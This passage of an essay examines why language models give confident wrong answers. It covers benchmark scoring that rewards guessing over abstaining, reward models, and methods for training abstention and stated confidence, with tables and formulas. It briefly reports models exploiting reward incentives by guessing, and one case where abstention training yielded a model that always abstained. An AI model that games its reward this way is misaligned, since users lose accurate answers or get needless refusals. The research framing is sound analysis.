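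Two charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, seem to count against the idea that imitation causes overconfidence. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but afterwards they matched it less well. If imitation were the cause, the model should have been overconfident from the start.

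But the charts show token probability, and the argument about imitation concerns tone. Suppose a calibrated model gives option B a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each. If it prints only "B", the reader doesn't see the 40%. To express its probabilities in words, a model would have to write sentences like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which Kalai and colleagues give as an example of unnatural language. Hardly anyone writes like that, so imitation can produce both calibrated probabilities and wording that doesn't express doubt.

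The damage from post-training may also be partly superficial. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and co-authors that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. The wrong temperature can make probabilities too extreme, but it doesn't change their order.

Imitation seems to make sounding sure the default, but this default is fairly easy to change. Kim and colleagues found that models express uncertainty much more often when the prompt invites them to say "I don't know". Imitation alone therefore can't explain why post-training, which could have changed the default, mostly left it in place.

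### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns

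0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8

More generally, with a chance p of being right and a penalty L for being wrong, guessing beats abstaining when

p > L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, it should answer even if it is very unlikely to be right.

Test scores affect a model indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. Reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of score directly as the reward.

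Two of the nine tests are collections of mathematics problems, so the argument also covers calculations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model trained on GSM8K with the usual reward gets zero for any reply without the correct number, including an honest refusal to answer.

The incentive to guess may be stronger for sums. A guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that misjudges 2% of close carries, as in the earlier example, would earn about 0.74 of a point on average by trying to add two 75-digit numbers. Only a model that cannot add would gain nothing by trying, because a random number would practically never match the total.

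The scoring argument explains why a model answers when it could abstain, but it is less good at explaining why the answer sounds sure. If the correct answer is 3 July, a grader could well give "possibly 3 July" the same score as "3 July". Tests of this kind give developers no reason to train a model to hedge, but they don't obviously discourage hedging either.

### What happens when errors cost points

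Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, the one that almost never abstained was slightly more accurate. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, that model would score −51 per 100 questions, and the one that abstained on about half would score −4.

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

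| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When each wrong answer lost a point, the remedy raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions.

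The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, a setup they call an "open rubric". The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

Prompts can also state a penalty for wrong answers to calculations. Those in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) add an "I don't know" option to GSM8K and set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Even that penalty would rarely justify abstaining on an ordinary sum now, because the strongest models in Mohsenvand's test made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits. It would matter mainly for much longer sums.

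Moon's paper replies directly to the open-rubric proposal. It tests 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The prompt gave partial credit for abstaining, set so that a model should answer only if its probability of being right was above a stated threshold. Abstention depended heavily on the prompt's wording but barely on the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by only −0.8 percentage points.

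Without the extra line, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of confidence. A model might abstain on a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. In the worst case, such inconsistencies affected 40% of a model's questions.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole problem, because on average the models barely adjusted to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct. A model told that this probability was 80%, for example, should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

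The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so this near-total failure may be limited to small models. It is also a weak objection to changing how tests are scored, because the change is mainly meant to alter what developers train for, and Moon tested models already trained under the old incentives. The results do show that a high abstention rate doesn't prove a model has understood the penalty.

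### Raters, reward models and readers

In one common method of post-training, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour an assured reply when they can't tell which one is correct, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the assistant.

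Some evidence fits this account. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites Leng et al. and Damani et al. for the finding that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Moon compared the same models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the preferred of two replies. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points.

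However, Moon measured token probabilities, and a model can assign a higher probability to the letter B without changing its prose. The four training recipes were also closely related, and the comparison doesn't show what in the preference data caused the rise. Rewards based only on correctness could also explain it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the standard reward for mathematics and code as based only on whether the answer is correct. Such a reward favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer and doesn't depend on human preferences.

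There is better evidence that people's trust depends on how a chatbot replies as well as on its accuracy. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, the more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more with its incorrect answers. Fact-checking tools didn't end this reliance, since some users always checked and others never did.

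Wrong advice can also make people surer of themselves. *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, covers five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The 3,132 participants answered hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With advice from an AI that was often wrong, people gave a third as many correct answers and were more than twice as confident.

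These studies concern friendliness, conversational style and the presence of advice, and none of the three findings isolates the effect of confident wording. They make it plausible that raters reward qualities other than truth. Inferring that raters reward confidence in particular is reasonable but less well supported.

This part of the explanation probably matters more for facts than for sums. A rater may have no quick way to check an obscure birthday, so tone can influence which answer they choose. Anyone can check a total with a calculator, and training on mathematics often uses software to mark the answers, so that a wrong total gets no reward however confident it sounds.

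### Whether a sum gives any warning

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport because the name was unfamiliar. Long sums have no obvious signal like this. Almost every pair of 20-digit numbers is new to a model, including the pairs it adds correctly, so unfamiliarity doesn't indicate which sums it will get wrong. It therefore seems easier to train a model to abstain on questions about unknown people than on sums it will get wrong. This is an inference from how the questions look, and the evidence on it is mixed.

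One result points in the expected direction. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for expressing uncertainty. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which mostly ask for a fact about a named person or thing, but on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. However, GPQA isn't a test of arithmetic, and a model has less reason to abstain on whichever set it answers more accurately.

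Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) provide evidence against the inference in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the right option. For one set of questions, all pure calculation, they trained Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on some categories and tested them on another. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

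The number of digits and the type of operation are visible in the question, and a model can learn which combinations it usually gets wrong. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* found that the size of the numbers alone could not explain the confidence GPT-3 was trained to express, so models may use subtler cues too.

The near-perfect correlation should be interpreted cautiously. The test category, easy multiplication, was close to several training categories, and the training set had roughly 100,000 questions. Training also changed the network itself, so the model might have become better at working out the right option, which would help it predict where the original version would fail, though this is speculation. An ordinary model has had no such training. Still, sums do seem to offer some warning of error, but it is less obvious than an unfamiliar name, and a model has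 to learn it.

### Training a model to abstain

If the usual reward encourages guessing, the obvious remedy is to change it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward that gives one point for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level.

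A model could earn full marks under that reward by abstaining every time. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* explains that the easiest way to raise the reward while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible is instead to keep the confident correct answers and abstain on the rest. But Moon cites a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce a model that always abstained.

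A smaller reward for abstaining avoids the problem in principle. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.4 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model scores higher on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of this reward and found that moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included competition mathematics, further evidence that abstention training isn't limited to unfamiliar names. However, those problems are much harder than plain sums, and they often look harder too.

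The trained behaviour can be brittle. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to a stated threshold, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A later version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed the test Moon had set in advance.

### Training a model to state its confidence

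A model could also keep answering and attach an accurate probability to each answer. The earliest demonstration, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of addition and subtraction question, then trained it on about 10,000 examples to state that accuracy as its confidence. The paper acknowledges that a correct answer to an easy question could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 usually failed on questions of that type.

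They compared the trained model with a constant forecast, which gave every answer the same probability. The Brier scores on two new sets of questions were as follows (lower is better):

| | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Constant forecast | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |

The training helped a lot on questions with several right answers, but on multiplication and division, the confidence learned in training was no better than giving the same number every time. GPT-3's ordinary token probabilities were clearly better than both. Training on one kind of arithmetic carried over only partly to another.

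More recent methods use reinforcement learning and reward the stated confidence along with the answer. One of these, RLCR, comes from a 2025 paper by Damani and co-authors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) groups it with methods that train correctness and confidence together. A simple reward of this kind subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

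reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its average reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81) = −0.27. If it states 30%, its average reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.09, the most it can get. Guessing still earns more than an abstention worth 0, but the model now has a reason to state its low confidence when it guesses.

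Even after a model is trained to state its confidence, the numbers can remain uninformative. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that, on programming problems, models trained with RLCR or a similar method mostly stated a few confidence values, and gave the same ones for right and wrong answers. This is partly because the model produces its confidence as sampled text, which training can adjust only indirectly, through a single reward for the whole reply. The paper's method, CREDO, reads out confidence in a way that training can adjust directly, and gives more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

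### Errors a model makes consistently

A more basic limit appears in what trained confidence actually measures. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with a second quantity, output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 when the probabilities are evenly spread and 1 when the model is certain of one option. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. This score is the same whether the favoured option is right or wrong.

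Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence read by a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many of the questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

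The confidence of models trained on calculations followed accuracy when they were tested on calculations, but followed consistency on science and medicine. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere, including on calculations. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns its own success rate only on questions close to those in its training, and relies on consistency elsewhere. A developer who calibrates a model on trivia should therefore not expect its confidence to fall on a miscalculation that it makes every time.

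The study used small models that answered without written reasoning, and the probe's number never appeared in their replies. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its own consistent errors, because it can store a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one. That seems more likely for popular misconceptions than for sums, where probes have found the correct digit inside a model about to write a wrong one.

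If trained confidence mostly follows how consistently a model gives the same answer, it should be lower for an invented birthday than for a popular myth, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for one three times. When adding numbers, the model might also have low confidence if a borderline carry makes its answers vary between two digits. Its confidence would probably stay high after a column shift if it misaligned the numbers the same way each time.
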